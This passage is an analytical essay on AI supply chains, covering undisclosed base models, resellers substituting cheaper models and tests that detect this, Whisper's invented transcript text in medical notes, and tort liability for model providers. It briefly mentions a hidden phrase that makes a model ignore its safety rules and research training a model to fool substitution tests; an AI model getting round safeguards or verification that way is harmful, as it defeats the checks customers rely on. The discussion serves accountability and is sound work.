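A company can only take precautions against a flaw it knows about. In the triage case, suppose the model provider's own tests show that the base model understates the urgency of some symptoms, and the provider mentions this deep in a technical document. The fine-tuner's engineers read the document, run a few checks on their medical version and decide that the extra training has solved the problem. Their brochure for the integrator gives a high overall accuracy score and leaves out the warning. The integrator's contract with the hospital promises "advanced medical AI" without naming a base model. Six months later the provider updates the base model and the error the fine-tuner thought it had fixed returns, but the nurse sees only a ranked list of patients.

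Nobody in this story has to lie. Each company tells its own customer what that customer asked about, and the warning still disappears.

### Products that do not name their base model

Cursor, which sells a code-writing tool to programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain them. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. All three companies knew what the base model was before Cursor's customers discovered it.

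The likely motive is commercial. Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out, so it benefits from having a model it can call its own. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. That is a fair answer to the claim that Cursor just relabeled Kimi, but it is little evidence of whether Kimi's flaws carried over. A flaw in the base model can survive any amount of further training that doesn't address it. A bank whose programmers used Composer 2 would have had no reason to look up security weaknesses in Kimi.

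Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports this openly alongside the model's price and size, so the secret did not last long. But Cursor's customers are programmers, who like to inspect software, and nurses using a triage assistant are much less likely to find a stray model name in it.

Undisclosed relationships between companies are hard to count, so *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts the ones that companies and journalists have made public. The researchers started with 36 large model providers. For each provider and each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for words such as "partnership", "licensing" and "acquisition", and downloaded the pages it found. A language model read every page twice and listed the relationships described there, including who supplied whom and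 the supporting text. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 100,000 relationships. After merging duplicates and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the researchers had a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

Of 50 relationships checked by hand, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and 45 of the other 46 were correct in every detail. The relationships the map includes therefore seem fairly reliable. The map can also show indirect dependence. One entry records that ByteDance gets OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, and the map places 852 organisations within two supply steps of OpenAI.

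The map's gaps are a bigger problem. About 80% of the links, counted month by month, rest on a single document, so many would be missing if the company involved had not issued a press release. The map links organisations, not products, so a hospital could learn that its supplier has a deal with a model provider, but not which model ranks its patients. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is best near the large providers. Coverage is probably worst among small software firms and their customers. A map of public documents could not have shown Cursor's use of Kimi before users discovered it.

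### The same name, a different model

A customer who knows the name of the base model may still not know which version of it is running. Technology executive Kostakis Bouzoukas writes in *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that when an update changes a product's behaviour, the records needed to explain the change may be split between the supplier and its customer.

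Ordinary monitoring of speed and uptime won't catch such changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* lists changes to a model's weights, numerical precision, caching and hardware that can alter its answers while those measures look normal. The paper proposes sending the service the same questions at intervals and testing whether the spread of answers has shifted. The fine-tuner could do this with descriptions of patients, but they would need to include the symptoms whose answers had changed.

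A related method can check whether a service provides the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts repeatedly to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculate whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a difference across the distortions they tried. In summer 2024 they tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

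That is more than a third, but it doesn't necessarily mean that 11 companies were cheating. A host may store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and some customers would happily accept that for a lower price. But a customer who had tested Meta's original would be relying on results for a slightly different model. The test also requires a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but customers can't get their own copy of a closed model, so they can check a reseller against the official service but have nothing to check the official service against.

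Resellers can be much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied unofficial ones, known as shadow APIs. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched a different model. A hospital's supplier would hopefully avoid such sellers, but the hospital can't easily find out where its supplier's suppliers buy access to models.

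It is becoming easier to detect when a service has completely replaced one model with another. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. Across 16 commercial services from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. Partial substitutions are harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes services that may send only some requests to a cheaper model. It also cites work in which researchers trained a weak model to fool this kind of test.

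Honest providers also make substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that they choose their own settings for randomness and repetition and often add hidden instructions, usually without documenting any of this. *AgentProv* (2026) found that hidden instructions cause tests based on a model's text to wrongly flag honest providers for substitution. Its own test instead checks which software tools the model uses.

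*API-TAIL* allows for these variations by calibrating its test on many legitimate settings. The test kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider diverted a tenth of requests to another model, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the change in 13 of 16 settings. That is good for such a difficult problem, but a customer should still be careful about accusing a provider. If 50 of 1,000 services diverted requests this way, a test with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false alarm rate would catch about 35 of them and wrongly flag about 66 honest ones, so only about one alarm in three would be genuine. Providers could make these tests more accurate by publishing their settings.

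### What the documentation leaves out

Developers publish documents about their models, but on the whole these have become less informative. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), which scores large developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect changes in the index's questions and in the companies it covers, rather than less disclosure.

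The details of how a model was tested matter more to a fine-tuner. Companies tend to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but they disclose much less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part and whether anyone could repeat them. They also say little about how far the test questions overlap with the training data. A fine-tuner may therefore see an excellent score on medical questions without knowing whether the answers were in the training data.

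Wan also reports above-average scores for companies that sell mainly to businesses, for developers of open models and for signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Business customers may get more information because they ask for it. The index measures public disclosure, so some customers may also get more in private. (The EU AI Act requires some disclosure to companies that build on general models.)

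A vendor that builds a product on another company's model may not take responsibility for that model, whatever the model's provider discloses. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, a law firm's advice for companies buying AI products, warns that a vendor may accept responsibility for its own tool but refuse to promise that the underlying model complies with the law. The vendor may also disclaim errors from models it doesn't control. A vendor with such terms has little reason to study the provider's list of known limits, because it has already told its customer that it isn't responsible for them.

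### How explanations degrade along a chain

Some information degrades along a supply chain even when every company tries to pass it on. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model that represents the chain as a directed graph, with an arrow from each model or dataset to every component made with it. A company can miss connections between components that lie beyond its "accountability horizon", the point past which it cannot see up the chain. For example, a fine-tuner might buy medical data from one firm and a base model from another without knowing that both firms used the same records. The finished model could then be overconfident about similar cases, and the fine-tuner would not know to check. The paper compares such a model to a blended soup because its ingredients are hard to separate afterwards.

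The first case study is about a hiring tool that has to explain its decisions to applicants but relies on models from other companies, such as one that reads CVs. A standard way to explain a model's output is to make many small changes to the input, record how the output changes, and fit a linear approximation. The hiring company can do this for its own model, but it needs the CV model's owner to provide an explanation of that model. It then combines the two explanations using the chain rule from calculus, multiplying the effect of a CV detail on the CV model's score by the effect of that score on the hiring decision.

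Both explanations are estimates, so both contain errors, and combining them can make the errors grow. Let *u* be the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and *v* the error in the final explanation after a chain of *d* models. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions:

*v* ≤ *C*ᵈ⁻¹ × *u* + *K* × (1 + *C* + *C*² + … + *C*ᵈ⁻²)

The constants *C* and *K* depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If *C* is 2, a chain of four models can multiply the original error by as much as eight and add as much as seven times *K*. Most chains may do better than this upper limit, but the researchers show that it can't be tightened in general.

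They then ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, in which each model could draw on several others. They compared the combined explanation with one from someone who could test the whole system at once. The two pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer and as each model used more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would consistently need to change more to reverse the decision than one who followed the whole-system explanation.

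The networks were tiny, and a company willing to pay for thousands of extra queries could test the upstream models itself. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the result has implications for any information passed along a chain. That is plausible for statistical estimates, such as an error rate that each company measures on different patients, but much less convincing for plain warnings. "Do not rely on this for chest pain" can pass through ten contracts unchanged if each company copies it. If the warning is missing at the hospital, someone either chose to leave it out or neglected to include it.

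The second case study tests whether a fine-tuner can undo choices made upstream. The researchers trained image models to tell land birds from water birds. Because water birds usually appear on water in the photographs, a model can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. The researchers trained base models to treat land and water backgrounds equally, using several mathematical definitions of fairness at different strengths. They then fine-tuned those models with separate fairness goals, producing more than 10,000 models in total.

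Stronger fairness requirements upstream left the fine-tuned models with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The upstream choice generally mattered more than the fine-tuner's own fairness goal. In the mathematical analysis, a fine-tuner can reverse the upstream constraint, but then does worse on its other aims. The researchers stress that they are not arguing against fairness, which they used as one example of a design choice.

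This result probably overstates how constrained a real fine-tuner would be. The experiment retrained only the last layer of each model, and a company that retrained more might escape more of the base model's influence. Still, the triage firm may find that every improvement on one group of symptoms makes another group worse, and may spend months adjusting its own training because nobody told it about a decision the provider made two years earlier.

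### Audits that stop at the direct supplier

A customer that distrusts the paperwork could ask to inspect the model. Contracts often let customers audit their supplier, but Loeb & Loeb warn that this right frequently does not extend to the foundation model's provider. They advise customers to get a promise that the supplier will make a good-faith effort to enforce its own audit rights, or at least pass on the reports that model providers make available. This is sensible advice for a customer with limited bargaining power, but a provider writes its standard reports for all its customers, so they are unlikely to cover how the model ranks chest pain.

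An audit can also test the wrong part of a system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that auditors mostly test either the base model alone or the finished product, and miss what happens in between. They imagine an employee telling a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another firm's software classifies this as a crisis, and the language model responds suitably to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. An audit of the language model would find nothing wrong with its response, because the mistake came earlier, and access to the weights of an open model would not reveal the mistake either.

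Bouzoukas argues that a product isn't ready to launch unless the customer's management could show, within one business day of a serious incident, what changed, who was affected and which safeguards worked. Few hospitals could meet that standard for a triage assistant if the fine-tuner and provider hold the logs, and it would be harsh to blame the hospital for that. The standard is more useful as a demand customers make before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

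Companies that find a flaw may not be free to talk about it. If the integrator's tests reveal the triage fault, a typical confidentiality clause would let the integrator tell the fine-tuner but not other integrators, since the results concern the fine-tuner's unpublished technology. Some software contracts also stop customers from publishing benchmark results. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests Oracle objected to in the 1980s. A right to reply would address sellers' reasonable complaint that rivals publish unfair tests, without silencing everyone else. Under these clauses, 40 integrators may each have to pay for tests to discover the same fault.

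Outside researchers are often better placed than customers to expose flaws, because they can test any model that is open to the public and publish what they find. One flaw in medical software became widely known this way.

### Whisper in medical notes

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022. It promoted Whisper as approaching human accuracy and made the weights available to download, so other companies could retrain the model and build it into their products. Whisper is very good at transcribing speech, but when a speaker pauses or there is only background noise, it sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody said.

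*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often OpenAI's transcription service invented text, using interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 clips, averaging ten seconds, and ran each through the service in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text often changes between runs, so they looked for clips where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They confirmed by hand that 187 clips, or 1.4%, had invented text. The true figure was probably higher, because this method would miss any invention that came out the same both times. Speakers with aphasia were affected more, apparently because they pause for longer.

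Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful. One speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Other inventions included relatives and health conditions. In another case, the transcript mentioned a drug that doesn't exist, "hyperactivated antibiotics", as the Associated Press reported in an investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. A researcher told them of finding inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. That is compatible with a low rate per clip, because a long meeting contains hundreds of ten-second stretches. (Schellmann also co-wrote the academic study, so these are not fully independent accounts.)

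OpenAI had publicly recommended against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where inaccuracy could seriously affect the outcome. The strength of the warning depended on how a company got the model. A spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement reproduced in Techyes' *Open ai whisper hospitals transcription hallucinations studies* (2024), that OpenAI's policies prohibited certain high-stakes uses through its own service. The document accompanying the downloadable weights only recommended against high-risk uses.

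Nabla, which has offices in France and the United States, had retrained Whisper on medical language for a product that transcribes consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using the product by October 2024, and that Nabla estimated it had transcribed 7 million visits. The company knew that Whisper could invent text. It deleted the original recordings for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons".

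OpenAI's warning had therefore reached the company that built the product, but the people using it had little means of checking for the flaw. Doctors saw a finished note and a reminder to review it, but without the recording they could check the note only against memory. Patients generally had even less to go on. Burke and Schellmann describe a California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who refused to sign a health network's form allowing it to share the audio of her child's appointment with vendors including Microsoft Azure, though they don't link that form to Nabla. Patients need to know how often the software invents symptoms as well as whether their recordings will be shared.

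Two days after the Associated Press story, Nabla (2024) published a defence. It had spent three years and $5 million training its own Whisper-based model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. Its software drafted a note instead of putting the transcript directly into the patient's record. It then split the note into single facts and used a language model to check each one against the transcript and the patient's background information.

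This check is useful when the software makes a mistake while writing the note. It is much weaker against Whisper's flaw, because an invented sentence would already be in the transcript that the note is checked against. The doctor's review is a better safeguard, since the doctor was in the room and usually reads the note soon afterwards. The doctor would probably notice a nonexistent drug but might miss an extra week of headaches, especially at the end of a long day.

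Nabla added that it had processed 9 million encounters and received feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians, none of whom had reported hallucination "as a significant issue". That is somewhat reassuring, but doctors can report only the errors they notice. Nabla also had a respectable reason for not storing every recording, since clinicians had told it that doing so would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. It let them save the audio of individual visits with the patient's consent. Nabla could have used a sample of those recordings to measure how often its notes contained invented text, but it gave no such figure in its defence.

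Whisper still invents text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a large version produced text for 86.88% of clips that contained no speech. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal calculations. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the rate for the same version at 40.3%, so the result depends heavily on which sounds researchers choose. None of these rates applies to an ordinary consultation, which is mostly speech. The reduction does show that a partial fix exists, but companies that have already downloaded Whisper have to hear about it and install it themselves.

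The flaw may also spread to products whose makers never used Whisper directly. Developers have trained newer models, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that Whisper's defects are therefore "not contained to Whisper". If a hospital asked whether a product contained Whisper, the supplier could truthfully say no even though the product had the same flaw.

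Independent testing has lagged behind new model releases. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 as a follow-up by the same team as the original study, tested six transcription services. All six had higher error rates for speakers with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. But the transcripts dated from October 2023, and Google had since released two newer versions of its model. A hospital using the study to choose software in 2026 would be reading about products from nearly three years earlier.

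### Do the reasons for secrecy justify hiding flaws?

Companies have real reasons to keep quiet about the models in their products, most obviously to protect trade secrets. A provider may have spent heavily on its training methods, and knowing a fine-tuner's choice of base model and data could help a rival copy the product. But a warning about a model's behaviour gives away very little of this information. The provider can disclose that its model understates the urgency of certain symptoms without revealing any weights or training data, and a competitor with access to the service could discover the fault anyway.

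Security is a stronger reason for withholding information in some cases. If a hidden phrase makes a model ignore its safety rules, announcing the phrase before there is a fix would help attackers. Software companies have dealt with this for decades by telling affected customers privately, agreeing a deadline for the repair and publishing the details later, so the people who need the warning still get it. The security reason doesn't apply to most ordinary errors, such as a triage model's poor judgement of chest pain, because hardly anyone could gain by exploiting them.

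Integrators also want to be free to change supplier. If the hospital's contract names one model, the integrator may need permission to switch to a better or cheaper one, or to use a backup during an outage. Customers benefit from that freedom too, and the contract could preserve it by letting the integrator switch at any time as long as it tells the hospital. Alternatively, the integrator could keep the model's name secret but pass on the known flaws. That would be far better than passing on nothing, but hospitals using different products still could not discover that they share a base model and compare their errors.

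Providers need to be selective about which errors they disclose, because large models make many small mistakes and a full list would bury the important ones. They could start with errors that they have confirmed and that could injure someone, such as the fabricated text in Whisper's transcripts.

Companies may also have a legal motive for keeping warnings vague, which they are less likely to mention. A precise written warning proves that the provider knew about the flaw. That could be expensive under a contract like OpenAI's, which lifts the liability cap for gross negligence. A broad warning against high-risk use is less risky for the provider and lets it argue that the customer ignored its advice. The provider's lawyers may therefore prefer the broad warning, even though the fine-tuner needs to know which symptoms to test for.

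## Suing a model provider without a contract in the United States and England

A provider worries about the wording of its warnings because people may sue it, sometimes without a contract. The patient in the triage case can sue in tort, the part of the law that imposes duties on people whether or not they agreed to them. The provider's disclaimers and liability caps don't bind a patient who never accepted them, but the patient has to prove much more than in a claim for breach of contract. A hospital that has lost only money faces further obstacles, because tort law mainly protects people's bodies and belongings.

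### *MacPherson* and *Donoghue*

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in New York State. While he was driving it, the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. There was evidence that Buick had not inspected the wheel and that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Buick argued that, under the rule from *Winterbottom v. Wright*, it owed a duty only to the dealer.

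New York's highest court rejected that argument in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Judge Benjamin Cardozo observed that the dealer was the person least likely to use the car, yet Buick claimed that he was the only person it had a duty to protect. He held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care, even without a contract, if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use the product "without new tests".

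In the triage chain, the integrator is in Buick's position and the model provider is in the wheel maker's. MacPherson had not sued the wheel maker, and Cardozo expressly left open whether he could have. Cardozo reasoned that a bad wheel would usually hurt a driver only if the car company also failed to inspect it, so the wheel maker's carelessness might be too remote from the injury.

Britain followed sixteen years later with *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought for her at a café in Paisley, and said that the opaque bottle contained the remains of a snail, which made her ill. The House of Lords ruled by three to two that she could sue the manufacturer if her account was true, but the case settled before that was proved. Lord Atkin said the duty covered products that reach the consumer as they left the maker, "with no reasonable possibility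 of intermediate examination".

Cardozo and Atkin both made the duty depend partly on whether somebody further down the chain would check the product. A model provider can fairly argue that it expected the fine-tuner and the integrator to test the model before it affected any patient. That defence is decent for a training flaw but poor for an update or serving flaw, because nobody downstream gets a chance to check for the flaw first. A provider has a better defence if it lets customers stay on the old version until they have tested the new one.

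### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the provider owed a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of a reasonable provider, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doubts that developers at the top of the chain will often owe a duty of care. In its July 2026 statement, as summarised in the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce considers a developer of general-purpose models unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because such models have so many uses. The developer of a narrow medical tool may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and difficult for clinicians to detect. The integrator probably owes the patient a duty on that test. Courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets,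 as Whittaker notes, so its view may carry some weight.

Much depends on whether the use was "unforeseeable". A provider that sells a healthcare version of its chatbot would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a hospital using its model. A ban on clinical use, like the one in Google's Gemini API terms, is useful evidence that the provider took a precaution, but it also proves that the provider foresaw the use. The provider's stronger argument is that nobody told it about this particular product, so it could not have tested the product.

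The patient would then need evidence of carelessness, such as internal test results that showed the fault before release, but the provider holds those results. In the United States, a claimant whose case survives an early motion to dismiss can usually demand the defendant's documents, which is one reason companies fight hard to have these cases dismissed early.

Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose the flaw delays treatment for 100 patients with the same condition. All 100 suffer lasting harm, which prompt treatment would have prevented in 40 of them. No one can tell which 40, so each patient has only a 40% chance of having been harmed by the delay. Under English law, each must prove that the delay more probably than not caused the harm, so all 100 would lose. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for the reduced chance of recovery after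 a delayed cancer diagnosis. Some American states do allow such claims, mainly against doctors. In states that don't, a provider could injure dozens of people and owe them nothing.

A claimant may still succeed when records are missing. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects English courts to draw inferences in a claimant's favour where the defendant failed to keep relevant information. It also suggests running simulations with different inputs or safeguards. In the triage case, an expert could enter the patient's symptoms into the base model and then into the fine-tuned version. If both understate the urgency, the fault probably came from the provider, but this test is possible only if someone kept the version that was running on the day.

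The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) warned the Taskforce about a different gap. If a court treated an AI system's own learning as a new event that broke the chain of causation, nobody might be liable for what the system did next. This is a reasonable worry about systems that keep learning in use, but it has little bearing on the triage assistant, whose weights stay the same until a company changes them.

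The Taskforce thinks a company that has actively pushed out updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care, which could discourage companies from issuing updates. A&O Shearman acknowledge this incentive but expect it to matter little, since withholding a fix could itself breach a duty and would make injuries more likely. They are probably right about the integrator, which is likely to owe a duty anyway, but a model provider that currently owes patients no duty has more reason to hesitate before issuing a fix.

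### Is a model a product or a service?

American law also lets a person injured by a defective product sue the business that sold it, without having to prove that the business was careless. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule, called strict product liability, in a 1963 case about a power tool that threw a piece of wood at its owner's forehead. The claimant must prove that the product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect caused the injury. If the defect is in the design, many states also expect the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

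Developers may argue that generative AI doesn't fit this analysis because nobody can link a particular output to a particular piece of programming, as an article in the National Law Review explains. But a claimant can criticise a car's brakes by showing how they perform, and the same should be true of a model. After a bad update, the previous version is a ready-made alternative design, since it ranked the symptoms correctly. The provider would reply that the new version is better at most other things, and a court would have to weigh those benefits against the risk.

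A strict liability claim fails at the outset if the model isn't a product. Courts have long refused to apply strict liability to words and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, by likening them to a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

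The leading ruling on an AI chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on an app called Character.AI. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

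The defendants argued that the app was a service. The judge noted that courts disagree about online platforms. A California state court had found Facebook "more akin to a service", while a federal court in the same state had allowed product claims about features of social media platforms. A Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a claim by someone hit by a Lyft driver. The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

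That distinction may not help the triage patient much, because the harm came from the output itself. The patient's best argument is that a ranking of patients by urgency is a working part of the machine, and much closer to an aeronautical chart than to an encyclopedia. The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution protects. At that early stage, the judge was "not prepared" to decide that the output was speech, so another court could still accept the argument.

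A model can reasonably be called a service. A customer who uses it through an API receives no copy, and the provider can change it every week. Professionals who answer each client's questions individually, such as doctors, are normally liable only for carelessness, since even a careful doctor is sometimes wrong. Providers can make the same argument about a model that answers questions on every subject.

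The case for calling a model a product is stronger when many companies use it. The provider designs the model once, sells it in bulk to customers who cannot inspect it, and can spread the cost of injuries across all of them. Those are the usual reasons for strict liability, and they don't depend on how the model is delivered. Focusing on delivery could lead to the odd result that downloadable weights are a product but the same model behind an API is not. The label matters a great deal because it brings in a body of law that some consider "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

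### When the model is one part of somebody else's product

Courts took decades to settle Cardozo's question about the wheel maker. In *Goldberg v. Kollsman Instrument Corp.* (1963), which followed an air crash blamed on a faulty altimeter, New York's highest court let a claim for breach of warranty go ahead against the aircraft's manufacturer but not against the altimeter's. The majority thought that a claim against the aircraft's manufacturer gave passengers enough protection. That protection is adequate only if the company that built the whole product can pay, and a small integrator may not be able to.

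Most American courts now allow claims against component suppliers, within limits. The usual rule comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, and doing so makes the product defective and causes the harm.

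Garcia used this rule against Google. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA, and she alleged that Google had invented and initially built the model underlying Character.AI. The judge wrote that Google had supplied no component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing services without which the product could not have existed. The judge held that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed. She contrasted an earlier case in which a company had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn, and that collaboration did not amount to substantial participation.

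The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, for which Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models. It also requires "substantial assistance", which a company doesn't give by providing only routine services. The judge noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

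A Google spokesperson denied that the company had created any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The National Law Review reports that in July 2025 the judge refused to let the defendants take an early appeal. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but they did not publish the terms. So nobody proved the allegations about Google, no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

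The triage patient would have one advantage over Garcia, because nobody would dispute that the provider's model was inside the product. The dispute would be over whether the model was defective. The provider would say that a general model is not defective just because it is weak at triage, as ordinary glass is not defective just because it makes a bad windscreen. It would add that the fine-tuner chose the model for a medical use and then altered it. This is a good argument, unless the provider advertised the model's medical skill.

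Whether the provider participated in the integration depends on how closely it worked with the fine-tuner. Selling standard API access is probably not enough, but sending engineers to help adapt the model for hospitals might be. *Liability for AI in the supply chain*, from the English law firm Farrer & Co, similarly distinguishes off-the-shelf systems, whose providers are hard to blame, from systems that a provider adapts to a customer's specified use. Unfortunately, this distinction gives a cautious provider a reason to avoid learning what its customers are building.

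### Warning the fine-tuner instead of the patient

A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about a danger even if the product is otherwise well made. A model provider has no practical way to warn a patient in an emergency department, so it would argue that it warned the fine-tuner and relied on the companies in between to pass the warning on.

California's Supreme Court explained when that works in *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016). Special Electric supplied crocidolite, an especially dangerous type of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which put it into cement pipes. William Webb handled the pipes at work without warning and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn Johns-Manville, which already knew a great deal about asbestos.

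The court accepted the principle but set two conditions. The supplier must either adequately warn the buyer or sell to one that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who will encounter the product. Whether the reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself. Special Electric lost. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but there was evidence that it may not have understood how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and little evidence that Special Electric had relied on it to warn anyone.

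The distinction between a general and a specific danger matters a great deal for AI. Every company that builds on a language model knows that such models make mistakes, but this is general knowledge, like knowing that asbestos is dangerous. It doesn't mean the fine-tuner knew that this model would understate these particular symptoms.

If the provider did mention the symptoms deep in a technical document, it would argue that the fine-tuner is an expert company whose engineers are paid to read such files. If the warning is clear, a court may well agree that it was adequate. It is more doubtful that the provider could reasonably rely on the fine-tuner to pass the warning on, because the danger is grave and the warning can easily get lost before it reaches the nurse. A provider that requires customers to pass on specific warnings, and sometimes checks that they do, would be in a much stronger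 position than one that just publishes a file.

A broad statement that the model is unsuitable for medical use protects the provider less than a precise warning. It might persuade a court that the fine-tuner misused the model, but it doesn't identify which symptoms are dangerous. If the provider knows that medical companies are among its regular customers, it will also struggle to argue that it relied on them to obey the statement. *Webb* therefore partly offsets the lawyers' preference for vague warnings, because a precise warning is the provider's best defence if it reaches the right people.

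### The hospital's financial losses

The hospital could try to sue the provider directly, outside the chain of contracts. If the hospital had to replace the assistant, pay staff overtime and cancel some operations, its losses would be purely financial, and American law generally allows recovery of such losses only through contract.

The leading decision on this economic loss rule is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). A shipbuilder ordered turbines for four supertankers from Delaval. The turbines malfunctioned and damaged themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued Delaval in tort for repairs and lost income. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself. Buyers can bargain over price and warranties, and Justice Blackmun feared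 that if tort law covered such losses, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". The decision concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar rule.

The reasoning suits a shipping company much better than a hospital that never had the chance to bargain with the provider, but the charterers lost even though they too had no contract with Delaval for the turbines. English courts reach much the same result, except where the defendant has assumed responsibility towards the claimant. This is hard to show against a provider that offers its model "as is" to strangers.

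The $900,000 that the hospital paid the patient is different because it stems from a physical injury. In England, the hospital could claim a share of it under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which is the route the Taskforce expects an NHS trust to take against the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool. The Act applies to anyone liable for the same damage, so the hospital could bypass the integrator and claim against the model provider. California has a similar right, called equitable indemnity.

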